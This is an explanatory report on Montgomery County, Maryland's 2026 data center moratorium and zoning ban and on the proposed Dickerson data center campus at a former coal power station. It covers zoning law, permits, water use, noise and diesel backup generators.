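# Montgomery County, Maryland's 2026 data center moratorium and the Dickerson power station campus

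## Who decides what may be built in Montgomery County, and how were data centers classified?

On July 28, 2026, the council of Montgomery County, Maryland, which borders Washington, D.C., voted to pause permits for large data centers for 18 months (the moratorium). The same day, it changed the zoning ordinance to prohibit large data centers in every zone until it writes permanent rules (the zoning ban). The dispute centered on Dickerson, on the Potomac River, where the California developer Atmosphere Data Centers wants to build a five-building campus at a retired coal power station. The county zones the site for heavy industry, but the site lies inside the Agricultural Reserve, an area of farmland and open space that a 1980 plan protects.

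### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building or group of buildings housing computers that store, process and transmit data. It contains servers, storage drives, cooling equipment and devices that manage power. The outside looks much like a warehouse, according to Atmosphere DC Dickerson Property Owner's *Petitioner's Statement in Support of Application and Statement of Operations*, the 2026 application for the Dickerson campus. Websites, streaming services and AI models run on data centers. The Montgomery County Office of Legislative Oversight's *Racial Equity and Social Justice (RESJ) Impact Statement* (2026) puts recent growth in demand for data centers at 20 percent a year.

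Montgomery Planning's *ZTA 26-01, Commercial Uses* (2026), a staff report from the county's planning department, gives the average size of a data center as about 100,000 square feet, the size of a large grocery store. Many data centers are under 20,000 square feet, smaller than a drug store, and the largest exceed a million, like a regional shopping mall. The staff took these figures from a Google AI search that drew on two published pieces, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

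The council's July measures are based on how much electricity a data center draws, which can differ greatly between buildings with the same floor area. The unit is the megawatt (MW), a million watts, which would run a thousand 1,000-watt microwave ovens at once. It measures the rate at which a building uses electricity at a given moment, not how much it uses over a month or a year. The council set its threshold for a large data center at 25 MW, enough to run 25,000 of those ovens, and a data center runs day and night.

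### The county's bodies and their powers

The County Council, which has 11 members, makes county law and controls zoning. When it acts on zoning, it sits as the District Council for the county's part of a planning district shared with neighboring Prince George's County. The county executive can veto what the members pass as the County Council, but not what they pass as the District Council. All 11 members voted for both July measures, according to *18 Month Moratorium + Companion Prohibition ZTA Passes at MoCo Council* (2026), a post by Mo-Co Alliance, which campaigns for the Agricultural Reserve.

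Council committees do most of the detailed work on a measure. They review it in a worksession, propose amendments and make a recommendation before the full council votes. Two committees handled data centers on July 22, 2026. Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles (2026) told their fellow councilmembers in *Data Center Legislation* that the Economic Development Committee (ECON) would take two competing moratorium bills and the Planning, Housing and Parks Committee (PHP) would take the zoning measure.

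The county executive, Marc Elrich, runs the county's departments, can give them orders, and can sign or veto bills. His power over land use is limited. In 2025 he opposed a zoning amendment that allowed multi-unit housing along transit corridors but could not block it, according to WTOP News' *Montgomery Co. executive slams council over zoning change to allow multi-unit housing* (2025). The same limit applied in June 2026, when he issued his own six-month pause on data center permits (the executive order). Elrich said it would not affect the Planning Board's work with Atmosphere, according to WTOP News' *Montgomery County rolls out six-month moratorium on data center permits* (2026).

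The Planning Board has five members, whom the council appoints. The executive can veto an appointment, a power described in Montgomery Perspective's *The County Executive's Least Known Power* (2018), a post on a local politics blog. The board only advises the council on master plans and zoning amendments, and the hearing examiner on individual projects. It decides other matters itself, including site plans. Since March 2023 it has had to prepare a climate assessment of every zoning text amendment, covering likely effects on greenhouse gas emissions and on the county's resilience to climate change.

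The hearing examiner works in the Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings. She takes testimony and exhibits at a public hearing and issues a written decision with conditions attached. The applicant must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the required facts are more likely true than not. Any party has 10 days to appeal to the county's Board of Appeals, which works from the same record and hears no new witnesses.

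The Department of Permitting Services, which answers to the executive, issues building permits. It also decides whether a proposed use that the zoning ordinance does not list is close enough to a listed use to count as that use. This second role mattered a good deal for data centers.

### Bills and zoning text amendments

The moratorium was a bill, and the zoning ban was a zoning text amendment (ZTA), a change to the wording of the zoning ordinance. A bill can require a department to temporarily stop issuing a kind of permit. A ZTA changes what owners may do with their land in each zone, and it stays in force until the council amends the ordinance again. Montgomery County Council's *How a Bill Becomes a Law* explains how bills pass, and the rest of this comparison comes from the county charter and the zoning ordinance.

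| | Bill | Zoning text amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | The council | The same members, as the District Council |
| Votes needed | 6 | 6 |
| Before the vote | Public hearing | Planning Board recommendation and public hearing |
| The executive's part | Has 10 days to sign or veto; if he does neither, the bill becomes law on the 11th day | May send a recommendation; no signature and no veto |
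| After a veto | 7 votes within 60 days enact the bill anyway | Does not arise |
| Takes effect | 91 days after it becomes law, or at once if it is an expedited bill, unless the bill sets another date | 20 days after adoption, unless the council sets another date |

Only the council's clerk signs a ZTA, to certify that the text is a correct copy of the council's action. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported on the day of the vote that the moratorium, as an expedited bill, would take effect as soon as Elrich signed it.

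### The steps a large project needs

The zoning ordinance contains a table with a row for each use and a column for each zone. A "P" means the use is allowed by right, an "L" means it must meet set limits, and a "C" means it is a conditional use. A blank cell means the use is not allowed in that zone.

A conditional use needs a public hearing and a finding that it meets standards the council has set in advance. Planning staff write a report, the Planning Board makes a recommendation, and the hearing examiner decides. The first Dickerson application took almost eleven months from filing to decision, including a postponement the applicant requested. *Hearing Examiner's Report and Decision*, Kathleen Byrne's November 2024 ruling on that application, divides the standards into two sets. One is specific to the use. The other applies to every conditional use and requires that the project substantially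 conform to the area's master plan, have adequate roads, water and other services, suit its surroundings, and do no "undue harm" to the neighborhood.

The harm test is narrow because inherent effects alone cannot justify a refusal. Under the ordinance, inherent effects come with any project of the same type, whatever its size, while non-inherent effects arise from something unusual about the site or the operation. In the Dickerson case, the planning staff classified the noise of backup generators and exhaust fans and the industrial look of the buildings as inherent, and Byrne agreed. A neighbor who objects to generator noise therefore has to show that something about the particular project makes the noise worse than usual.

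The developer next submits site plans, which are detailed drawings of buildings, parking, grading, landscaping and lighting. County agencies check wells, septic systems, stormwater and fire access at this stage. A developer may submit site plans in phases. In *Dickerson Power Plant, Conditional Use No. CU202413* (2024), its staff report on the first application, Montgomery Planning expected the developer to submit new site plans with each phase of construction, return to the hearing examiner each time to modify the conditional use, and file a final forest conservation plan for the land in that phase.

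Only then does the Department of Permitting Services issue building permits.

A data center may need state permits as well as county approval. A developer that wants to cool its computers with river water needs a water appropriation permit from the Maryland Department of the Environment. In its 2026 application, Atmosphere DC Dickerson Property Owner reported that its request was still pending, and that the permit would limit how much water the campus could withdraw and how warm the water could be when it was returned to the river. The department also issues air-quality permits for the large diesel generators that data centers keep for power failures. In a January 2026 letter accompanying Montgomery County Council's *Zoning Text Amendment (ZTA) 26-01, Commercial Uses* (2026), the three councilmembers who sponsored the measure acknowledged that energy and water use lie beyond the zoning ordinance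 and need the state's involvement.

### A data center as a "cable communications system"

Until July 2026, the ordinance did not define data centers or list them in its use table. Officials had to find the nearest listed use and settled on "cable communications system".

The definition of that use lists hardware ranging from antennas and amplifiers to laser beams and satellites, along with any other equipment or structures. The hardware must serve a purpose such as "storing, processing, or distributing audio, video, digital or other forms of" electronic signals. The signals must also be "distributed by wire or cable to subscribing members of the public".

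The first part fits a data center because the building's purpose is to store and process digital signals. The second is harder to apply because a cable company has subscribers, while a large data center may have only one or a few corporate tenants. In a July 2026 letter to the council, quoted by The Banner, Atmosphere and the owner of the Dickerson land referred to "the future data center user", in the singular. One could answer that everyone who uses a phone or a computer depends on data storage somewhere, so a data center serves the public even if people never sign a contract with its operator. Planning staff came close to making this argument in 2024 when they discussed another part of the Dickerson application. Whether being served in this way makes the public "subscribing" members is open to argument.

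The applicant had stated that its data centers met the definition, the planning staff agreed, and the zoning section of the Department of Permitting Services had confirmed that reading. Byrne agreed in a single sentence, then turned to the standards specific to the use.

The council had written those standards for cable television, and they fit data centers loosely. One sets the distance between a tower and the property line, and Byrne found it inapplicable because the applicant planned no tower. She also found the rules on community access studios and county cable franchises inapplicable. A ban on offices in residential zones had no bearing on industrial land. The remaining two exempt cable systems from screening and allow their lines to run through any zone without a conditional use. The specific standards therefore required nothing of a data center, and none dealt with cooling water, generators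 or electrical load. All the scrutiny had to come from the general standards, including the harm test, which allows for inherent effects.

On paper, the classification also let a developer apply to build a data center of any size almost anywhere in the county. Because cable lines have to go everywhere, the use table lists cable systems as a conditional use in 26 of its 27 zones, including those for farmland and detached houses. They are permitted outright in the remaining zone, the Life Sciences Center. A developer seeking a conditional use would still have had to persuade the hearing examiner that the site was suitable.

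In June 2026 the Department of Permitting Services reversed its position. *Data Centers in Montgomery County*, a letter from the department's director, Rabbiah Sabbakhan (2026), to the Planning Board on the day of the executive order, told the board to disregard all earlier advice on the subject. The test for an unlisted use is whether it resembles a listed one in "impact, nature, function, and duration". Sabbakhan concluded that data centers, as the executive order defined them, resembled no listed use, so they were not an approved use anywhere in the county. He did not work through the four criteria, so the letter does not explain what was wrong with the department's earlier view. His reading of the ordinance is at least as plausible as the earlier one, given how poorly the cable standards suited the buildings. But it came from a department under the executive's direction, in support of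 the executive's own order, and another director could reverse it in the same way. A definition in the ordinance itself is harder to change, since that takes six votes and a public hearing.

### The four data centers the planners found

Data centers were already operating in the county while officials argued over how to classify them. For its February 2026 report, Montgomery Planning consulted datacentermap.com, a commercial directory for buyers and investors, and identified four data centers.

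The largest of the four data centers, on Prosperity Drive in Silver Spring, has 214,000 square feet on about 10 acres. The next largest, on Century Boulevard in Germantown, has about 114,000 square feet on 14 acres. Both are the main use of their buildings and are in the Commercial/Residential (CR) zone, which mixes businesses with housing. The other two share office buildings with other tenants. One of these, on Seven Locks Road, is in the City of Rockville, which has its own zoning.

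None of the four is on industrial land, and all are close to homes. By contrast, the original January 2026 version of the zoning measure would have confined new data centers to industrial zones. The planners also doubted that one set of rules could suit every size, and suggested three classes: small, up to 20,000 or 25,000 square feet; medium, up to 150,000 or 200,000; and large, above that. Under these classes, the Germantown building is medium and the Silver Spring one is large.

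The count of four is a minimum because the directory mostly covers companies that sell cloud storage or rent out space for other firms' computers. The planners thought that private businesses, research facilities and institutions in the county probably had their own computer rooms that would meet the January definition. They recommended that the council exempt such rooms if they only support a business on the same site.

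## What is proposed at the Dickerson power station site?

Atmosphere's site is in the far northwest of the county, on land that housed a power station for more than half a century. The station has closed, but its transmission lines, substations and river pipes are still there, and Atmosphere's plan depends on reusing some of them.

### The coal station and its new owner

The Dickerson Generating Station opened in 1959, and its three coal units had a combined capacity of 588 MW, according to Nature Forward, an environmental group that supported the county's pause. The station ran its turbines on steam from river water and sent warm water back to the Potomac through a channel about 1,400 feet long. Around 1990, the U.S. Olympic team and a local concrete company put boulders in the channel to make a whitewater course, where paddlers could train comfortably even in February.

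In 2016 GenOn, which ran the station, agreed to pay more than $2 million for penalties and environmental projects to settle a state complaint that Dickerson and another coal station were illegally polluting the Potomac and Patuxent rivers with nitrogen. In 2020 GenOn announced that it would retire Dickerson, citing poor economic conditions and the cost of environmental compliance. The shutdown was complete by 2022, and Terra Energy bought the site.

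Terra's vice president, Jeffrey Ferrel, described the property under oath in October 2024, according to the Montgomery County Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings' *Transcript of Hearing* (2024). He said that much of the cleanup came before the purchase and that Terra used a state voluntary cleanup program to finish the rest. Crews had removed the coal from the storage yard, dug out the soil until it tested clean, and refilled the ground. The yard still cannot have a basement or a well. The main building, 11 stories high on its river side, was still standing.

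Terra still owns the land. Atmosphere is the "contract purchaser" of about 110 acres, meaning it has agreed to buy them but has not completed the sale.

### The land and its neighbors

The Potomac, the C&O Canal and the national park land beside it border Terra's tract on the west. Farms and scattered houses lie to the north and east. To the south, the county burns about 1,500 tons of waste a day in an incinerator that can generate about 52 MW, and it composts leaves and yard trimmings on a separate site of about 120 acres. Trains carry waste to the incinerator across Terra's land. Gas turbines on a neighboring property can produce about 330 MW but usually run only when demand peaks, on very hot or very cold days.

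Atmosphere argues that a data center would affect its surroundings less than the coal station did or the plants still running nearby do. Nature Forward sees those plants as a reason for concern, because people around Dickerson already live with a disproportionate share of pollution. The zoning test favored Atmosphere's view in 2024, when Byrne found the project compatible with its neighborhood partly because of the heavy industry next door and the site's own industrial past. Her other two main reasons were the distance to homes and the plan to build only on industrial land.

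The tract lies wholly inside the Agricultural Reserve but is split between two zones, Heavy Industrial (IH) and Agricultural Reserve (AR). Sources disagree about its size. Byrne's decision and Atmosphere's petition both put it at about 758 acres, but the Montgomery County Planning Board's *Forest Conservation Plan No. F20240620* (2024) covers about 679. Only the smaller total is broken down by land type, with 239 acres industrial and 440 agricultural. It is also probably closer to what Terra owns, because Terra's lawyer, Robert Harris, told the hearing that his client had bought 680 acres. The campus would occupy about 110 acres of the industrial land in either case.

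### The 2024 approval

Terra applied in December 2023 for permission to build data centers and a battery storage facility, without having designed either in detail. It wanted a general approval for contracting and financing, according to Montgomery Planning's *Dickerson Power Plant* (2024). Harris said at the hearing that designing specific buildings would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The Planning Board reviewed the application on September 5, 2024, and unanimously recommended that the hearing examiner approve the conditional use. It also approved a preliminary forest conservation plan, under which Terra would clear about 19 acres of forest and protect about 398 acres with a permanent easement.

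Ferrel was Terra's only witness at Byrne's hearing on October 3. Caroline Taylor, the only other person to testify, represented two local groups, the Montgomery Countryside Alliance and the Sugarloaf Citizens Association. Taylor supported the batteries and did not oppose the data centers outright. She wanted a closer look at diesel generators, stormwater and the effect of warm water on the river. She also questioned whether Byrne had the power to grant a general approval.

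Byrne agreed that she did not. She judged the outline plan against the ordinary standards instead, found that it met them, and approved it on November 20, 2024. She attached conditions to make up for the missing detail. Planning staff had suggested letting the hearing examiner decide, phase by phase, whether a change was major or minor. Byrne required a major modification, with detailed plans, for any change to the site drawing. She also required the developer to specify whether it would cool the computers with air or liquid, because she thought the staff had assumed air.

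*Amendment to the Hearing Examiner's Report and Decision* (Montgomery County Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings, 2024) added two more conditions on December 5. Terra's lawyer requested them to accommodate Taylor, who had promised not to appeal. One bars well water for cooling. The other calls for backup power from batteries, natural gas generators or some other source, and rules out diesel as a primary fuel unless the developer shows that it is required. Any diesel system must also capture emissions.

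### How many data centers did the county first approve?

Atmosphere says the original plan had seven data centers, while Nature Forward describes a two-building project. The 2024 record supports Atmosphere's number. Terra's site drawing showed two data centers beside the river, where the coal station stands, and five more on open ground uphill. Each had its own administration building and warehouse. Nature Forward may have mistakenly counted only the two by the river.

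The number of data centers was never firmly set at seven. The floor areas in the application average about 37,000 square feet per data center in both groups, which suggests that the buildings on the drawing were placeholders. Ferrel testified that the final count would probably be "between seven and ten", depending on building size and how much power and water the developer could get. Byrne's conditions did not set a number, although they tied the approval to the drawing.

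### The plan in the 2026 petition

Atmosphere filed an amendment application with the planning department in early December 2025, according to its lawyers, Wallace and Cirner (2026). The petition to the hearing examiner followed in May 2026. It proposes five data centers, along with administrative and storage buildings.

The new site matches the uphill ground in the 2024 drawing. Both cover about 110 acres just east of the rail line and have five data centers. Atmosphere therefore seems to have kept the uphill group and dropped the two buildings by the river, where part of the land floods. Ferrel had committed Terra to demolishing the old coal station, partly to make room for the riverside data centers. But the station stands outside the 110 acres and still belongs to Terra, so building the campus would not in itself remove it.

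The table compares what Byrne approved, including the December conditions, with what Atmosphere now proposes.

| | 2024 approval | 2026 petition |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Seven on the site drawing | Five |
| Maximum height | 70 feet | 65 feet |
| Most employees on site at once | 85 | About 85 |
| Parking spaces | 165 | 284 |
| Cooling | Air or liquid, for the developer to specify later | River water |
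| Backup power | Batteries, gas or another source; diesel only if the developer shows a requirement | Diesel generators |
| Battery storage | Part of the project | A separate project with a different owner |
| Construction | In phases | In a single phase |

The campus would run around the clock with about 250 employees in total. Atmosphere DC Dickerson Property Owner puts the nearest residential property about 2,500 feet away, a little under half a mile, with forest in between. Ferrel gave similar distances in 2024, measured from the edge of the land that Terra planned to disturb, so the buildings would probably be somewhat farther from neighbors. Atmosphere expects the campus to add fewer than 50 trips in the busiest hour. Traffic would use a private road off Martinsburg Road, a public road that the county protects as a "rustic road" and that Atmosphere does not plan to change.

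Atmosphere would build a substation on the campus. FirstEnergy, the utility that would supply the power, would build a switchyard next to it at Atmosphere's expense. The switchyard would connect the campus to the high-voltage lines, and the substation would lower the voltage for the buildings. Although all the buildings would be on industrial land, the switchyard would be on land zoned for agriculture, where the ordinance permits utility connections by right.

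The diesel generators are harder to reconcile with the 2024 approval. Atmosphere DC Dickerson Property Owner argues that even a momentary power failure can destroy data, and that diesel is the most reliable proven way to restore high-capacity power instantly. The generators for the servers and cooling equipment would have selective catalytic reduction, which uses a chemical reaction to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and particulate filters, which trap soot. Atmosphere does not commit to these controls for the smaller generators that would run lighting and other building systems.

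However, the December 2024 condition calls for a demonstrated requirement, and showing that diesel is the most reliable option may not satisfy it. Other large data centers have used gas or batteries for at least part of their backup, so the hearing examiner could reasonably ask why this one cannot. Atmosphere said it would submit more information on the diesel system before the hearing.

Nature Forward describes Atmosphere's application as also covering battery storage, but the petition covers only data centers, and its map marks the battery site as separately owned. Terra's original plan was for the batteries to supplement the data centers' supply when grid power ran low. The petition does not mention this arrangement.

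### 300 or 360 megawatts, 110 or 170 acres?

Published descriptions of the campus differ on its capacity and acreage. In March 2026, Atmosphere's website advertised 300 MW on 170 acres (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026). Bisnow's *Next Door To Data Center Alley, A Community Debates Whether To Welcome*, an article in a commercial real estate publication, gives 300 MW on 110 acres. Data Center Map's *Atmosphere Dickerson*, an entry in the directory that the county's planners consulted, lists 360 MW on 170 acres. Nature Forward gives the capacity of the current five-building plan as 360 MW.

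The petition and the purchase contract both cover about 110 acres. In 2024 Ferrel described the uphill site as about 110 acres and the riverside site as about 60, which add up to 170. The 170-acre figure therefore probably dates from a plan that used both sites.

The petition contains no figure in megawatts, so it does not settle the capacity. Nature Forward was writing after the July votes, so 360 MW may be the newer number. Both figures could also be right, because developers sometimes count only the power that reaches the computers and sometimes include cooling and other equipment. A campus with 300 MW of computers and 60 MW of other demand is plausible, but that is a guess. Either figure is at least 12 times the county's 25 MW threshold for a large data center.

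### Why the site attracts a developer

About seven transmission lines, at 230,000 and 500,000 volts, already cross Terra's tract, and Ferrel testified that the project would need no new line. He contrasted this with Northern Virginia, where developers have put data centers among homes and hotels, and each one needs its own substation and power connection. He called the result "a land use mess". At Dickerson, several buildings could share the same equipment behind half a mile of trees.

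Lines on the property do not guarantee that enough power is available. Ferrel explained that a large customer must first request a load study, stating how much power it wants and when. The utility replies with how much it can deliver, and the customer pays for the connection. The lines at Dickerson once carried power away from a 588 MW power station. A campus drawing 300 to 360 MW would use more than half that amount, and other power stations would have to generate it.

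Atmosphere could make a similar saving by reusing the coal station's river intake and discharge structures, if the state grants a water permit. The intake building is still in place, with three six-foot-diameter pipes running under the canal, and so is the discharge channel.

The zoning was also favorable until July 2026. All 110 acres are zoned industrial, and Terra already had a 2024 conditional use approval for data centers there, although Atmosphere still needed a further decision on its actual design. Wallace and Cirner cited the zoning, the approval, the transmission lines, the existing cooling infrastructure and the distance from homes when they urged the council not to adopt a moratorium. They warned that a pause could "quite possibly derail the project".

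The site is also attractive because it is close to the data centers across the Potomac. Dickerson is about 11 miles from Ashburn, in Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of a cluster known as Data Center Alley. Bisnow cites a count of 663 data centers in Virginia and 44 in Maryland. Being near the cluster shortens the delay when computers in different buildings exchange data and gives a new campus access to the networks that meet there.

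Atmosphere plans to use a fiber network called QLoop for that connection. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, describes it as a 43-mile conduit system running from a data center development in Frederick County, Maryland, to Leesburg in Loudoun County and back. It can hold more than 200,000 strands of fiber. Ferrel told the hearing in 2024 that a fiber loop on this route was about 90 percent complete and that he believed the stretch across Terra's land was finished.

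### The developer and its missing tenant

Atmosphere, the company planning the Dickerson project, had not yet delivered a data center when Bisnow reported on it in March 2026. It also had data centers planned in Moncks Corner, South Carolina; Kansas City, Missouri; and Nashville. The investment firm AGC Equity Partners has taken a stake in the company, according to Shih (2025) in *Atmosphere Data Centers receives investment from AGC Equity Partners*.

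Atmosphere does not name a tenant in the petition, and Terra did not name one in 2024. Ferrel hoped that a single company would develop the whole property. He said the largest technology companies usually build and run their own data centers, while most other developers rent space to many customers, which might include a hospital system and a university.

The intended use is not settled either. In the petition, Atmosphere describes storing digital records and hosting websites, in wording that closely follows Terra's original application. The Data Center Map entry promotes the campus for AI and high-performance computing, which is more believable for a site of 300 MW or more. The use affects the design because computers built for AI draw more power and give off more heat in the same floor space than ordinary servers. Ferrel said in 2024 that power and water would determine the number and size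 of the buildings, so a tenant with different needs could lead Atmosphere to change the plan again.

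## What would the campus do to the river, its neighbors and electricity bills?

Opponents of the Dickerson campus talk mostly about water, noise, diesel exhaust and electricity bills. Atmosphere has replied to each objection, but several of its replies depend on studies by its own consultants or on state permits that were still pending in mid-2026. The two sides disagree most about water, and official documents give maximum figures for the campus that differ fourfold.

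### How much river water would the campus use?

Withdrawal is the water a plant takes from the river, and consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. The coal station withdrew a great deal but consumed little, because it ran river water through once and sent it back warm. A data center that cools by evaporation withdraws far less water but consumes a larger share of it.

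Nature Forward took its figure of two million gallons on peak days from Atmosphere's 2025 application for a state withdrawal permit. The numbers appear in the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Subscription List* (2025), a public notice of new applications. In its May 2026 petition to the hearing examiner, Atmosphere used much lower figures, which it attributed to a February report by the engineering firm GAI Consultants.

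| Gallons a day | 2025 state application | 2026 petition |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 200,000 | 69,300 |
| Maximum | 2,001,600 | 500,000 |

In both versions the average is far below the maximum, because the campus would need river water mainly in hot weather. Atmosphere would draw it only when it is above 75 degrees outside, according to Montgomery Countryside Alliance's *Infrasound* (2026), a page of posts by the group, also called Mo-Co Alliance.

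Some residents mistook the maximum for everyday use. Krause (2026), in *Testimony on ZTA 26-01 Data Center Commercial Uses*, told the council that the developer had applied to use two million gallons "each day", and Baker (2026) made the same mistake. Nature Forward correctly called the two million gallons a peak-day figure, but compared it with what 14,000 households use on an average day. At the same rate per household, the petition's average would supply about 485 households and its maximum about 3,500.

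Atmosphere does not explain in the petition why its figures fell. In June its chief executive, Chuck McBride, accused the alliance and the Sugarloaf Citizens Association of misrepresenting how much water the campus would use. The alliance replied that it had used the only public figure it could find, and had asked for updated permit requests but not received them.

A change in the cooling design would account for the drop. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Evaporating two million gallons of water a day carries away roughly 210 MW of heat, more than half of what a 300 to 360 MW campus would produce, while evaporating 500,000 gallons carries away only about 53 MW. Fans that blow outside air over the cooling equipment would probably remove the rest. Atmosphere may therefore have saved water by relying more on fans, an inference that matters for the argument about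 noise.

The lower figures are also not yet binding. The department will set the legal limit in the permit, and it warned in its notice that projects may change significantly during review. If the permit allowed two million gallons, Atmosphere could take that much on a hot day unless the hearing examiner imposed a stricter condition.

### Would the campus strain the Potomac?

Wallace and Cirner, Atmosphere's lawyers, told the council that the campus would draw "hundreds of millions of gallons less water daily than the coal plant". They gave no figure for the station. The claim is plausible, because coal stations that use river water only once need a lot of it. But the comparison favors the campus, because the station returned nearly all its water, while the Montgomery Countryside Alliance reports that the campus would lose 67 percent to evaporation and other causes. The station has also closed,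 so any water the campus took would be a new demand on the river.

At that rate of loss, the campus would consume about 335,000 gallons on a peak day under the petition, or 1.3 million under the 2025 application. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB) gives technical support to the Washington area's water suppliers. ICPRB's *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* puts the peak consumption of all data centers upstream of the area's intakes at about 300,000 gallons a day. Dickerson alone could roughly double that total, or multiply it more than fivefold if the 2025 figures stand. The campus would also take water directly from the river, which none of the basin's existing data centers has a permit to do. They get their water from public suppliers.

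These amounts are still small for the Potomac. Upstream users of all kinds consume about 125 million gallons a day in summer, and the Washington area's demand peaks at about 600 million in August, according to a blog's summary of a talk by Alimatou Seck, a water scientist at the commission (Green Risks, 2025). Even 1.3 million gallons a day is about 1 percent of that upstream consumption. GAI's statement that the state regards the petition's amounts as *de minimis*, or too small to matter, is therefore believable.

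The combined water use of many data centers is a more serious worry. The Dickerson campus would take most of its water on hot days, when the river tends to be low and other people need more. Forecasts of demand from wider data center growth vary greatly. The BayNet's *As Data Centers Multiply In The Chesapeake Region, Water Use Increases Too* reported a preliminary projection by Seck that data centers could need 200 million gallons of Potomac water a day by 2050 if growth went unchecked. *Data centers raise water supply risks in DC metro area, report finds* (Willson, 2025) gave a maximum of 22.2 million for the Washington region. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the large difference between them makes planning difficult.

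Opponents have also overstated how much water data centers use now. The alliance says existing data centers take 12 percent of the Potomac in summer, which is hard to reconcile with ICPRB's description of their current consumption as relatively small.

Better records would help, and Seck (2026), who prepared a fact sheet for the commission, called for more openness about data centers' daily water use. *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* warns that if regulators consider permits one at a time, they may not notice stress on a river until it has passed a critical threshold. Baker asked whether data centers would have to cut back when the water utility asks residents to do so. The state could require this in the Dickerson permit.

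### Warm water, bleach and coolant

Atmosphere also needs a state permit for the water it returns. The Montgomery Countryside Alliance received the permit application in July 2026 as a party to the zoning case. Its *Take Action* (2026) gives the average discharge as 443,000 gallons a day, more than six times the average withdrawal given in the petition.

Even if the average covers only the days when the campus discharges water, the figures are inconsistent. A campus that withdrew 500,000 gallons and lost 67 percent would return only 165,000. To return 443,000 gallons, it would have to withdraw about 1.3 million, which fits the 2025 application better than the petition. The discharge may include water from other sources, or the loss rate may be wrong. Either way, the state and the hearing examiner need one consistent set of numbers.

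The temperature of the returned water is also uncertain. In 2024 Terra's lawyer said in conversation that the earlier plan might return water 6 degrees warmer than it came in, according to Montgomery Countryside Alliance's *Terra Energy Data Center Proposal* (2024). Atmosphere says the state will set a maximum temperature.

Adding 443,000 gallons of water 6 degrees warmer to a river flowing at 400 million gallons a day would raise the river's temperature by less than a hundredth of a degree once the water had fully mixed. Fish near the outlet could experience much more warming, and the alliance pointed out that high river temperatures had killed fish that summer. Bewley (2026) testified in February that nobody had studied the cumulative effect of sustained warm-water releases on the Potomac. One campus would probably not change the river as a whole, but her objection is stronger if several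 data centers discharge into the same stretch.

Chemicals are a separate risk. The alliance says that Atmosphere would make bleach on site, add it to the cooling water to kill organisms, and neutralize it before returning the water. Richard Thoms, a Dickerson resident who worked on industrial cooling systems for 36 years, raised the risk of coolant spills in *Written testimony regarding ZTA 26–01*. He wrote that a data center of this kind typically has two sets of pipes filled with ethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, and that each building would need several tanker trucks of it. The site is above the aquifer that supplies local wells and upstream of a drinking-water intake. Atmosphere has promised not to use drinking water for cooling, which protects the wells from depletion but wouldn't prevent spills.

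Atmosphere and Thoms disagreed about who should judge these risks, and when. The January zoning measure would have required developers to avoid or minimize harm to rivers and wetlands "to the maximum extent practicable". Wallace and Cirner called this too vague for a hearing examiner to apply, and asked the council to accept compliance with existing environmental law instead. Thoms thought later state review was not enough, and wanted the developer to prove, before any zoning approval, that its cooling systems would not consume or contaminate drinking water. Taken literally, that could rule out any system that evaporates river water. Asking for the engineering analysis early is more reasonable, since the hearing examiner has to decide whether the project would harm the neighborhood.

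### Noise

Atmosphere commissioned a noise study from the consulting firm Ramboll and says in its petition that the study shows the finished campus will comply with the county noise ordinance. The petition contains no predicted sound levels. Atmosphere also argues that a water-cooled data center is quieter than an air-cooled one.

The water figures weaken that argument. If water can carry away at most about 53 MW of heat, and the campus uses no river water below 75 degrees, fans would probably do most of the cooling for most of the year. They would also run at night, when neighbors are most likely to notice them.

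Distance helps Atmosphere more, because sound from a single source is about 28 decibels quieter at 2,500 feet, roughly the distance to the nearest home, than at 100 feet. The 2026 layout also leaves out the riverside buildings, which addresses the alliance's 2024 complaint that two data centers would stand within about 120 feet of the property line by the canal towpath. In June, Leslie Saville, a retired county planner, still listed noise and vibration for canal users among her concerns.

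In his testimony on the zoning measure, Thoms said that neither Terra nor Atmosphere had supplied specific data that anyone could verify or use in a noise analysis. He argued that a useful analysis needs details of the main and backup power and cooling systems. He added that a sound lasting 15 minutes is enough for the noise ordinance to apply, so it could cover generator tests.

The Ramboll study partly addresses his objection, because reviewers now have something to examine. But Atmosphere has not named a tenant, and Thoms pointed out in June that a large technology company would probably choose its own mechanical equipment, so the study could describe machines that are never installed. He and the alliance also complained that nondisclosure agreements kept parts of the plan from the public. A condition requiring the developer to repeat the study with the final equipment, and to measure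 the noise again once the campus is running, would address many of these concerns.

Campaigners have also raised concerns about infrasound, sound too low for people to hear. The alliance says people feel it as pressure, that it causes vertigo, nausea and sleeplessness, and that the county's ordinance does not cover it. Action Network's *Data Centers in MoCo*, a campaign letter to officials, says infrasound can reach up to five miles and that Atmosphere called a vibration study unwarranted.

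The alliance's best support is a New York Times article that cites Scott Hamilton, an acoustics consultant who works on data centers, and explains that ordinary noise measurements can miss very low frequencies. That is a good reason to measure those frequencies, but it does not show that a data center would make people ill half a mile away, let alone five miles. Measurements near a working data center of similar size would be more informative than anything either side has offered.

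Enforcing the noise limits may be a bigger problem than the limits themselves. The county acts on noise complaints, and the alliance doubts that a complaint would shut down a billion-dollar project once it was running. Thoms thought engineers could easily solve the noise problems and worried more about the water.

### Diesel generators

Atmosphere does not give the number of backup generators in its petition. The Montgomery Countryside Alliance puts it at 149, with monthly tests.

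A data center in nearby Frederick suggests that this number is realistic. The Maryland Department of the Environment approved 99 diesel generators there (*Maryland Department of Environment Approves Air Permit for Frederick Data Center*, 2026). According to the department's response to public comments (2026), 92 of them can each produce 2,750 kilowatts. If the Dickerson generators were the same size, 149 of them would supply about 410 MW, more than enough for a 360 MW campus.

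The pollution controls would be similar too. Frederick's large generators have selective catalytic reduction and particulate filters, which Atmosphere also proposes for Dickerson. The state's description lists no such controls for Frederick's seven smaller generators. In normal operation, the equipment removes most of the soot and most of the nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, but it does not reduce carbon dioxide. Catalytic reduction works poorly until the exhaust is hot, so it removes a smaller share of the nitrogen oxides during a short test than during a long run.

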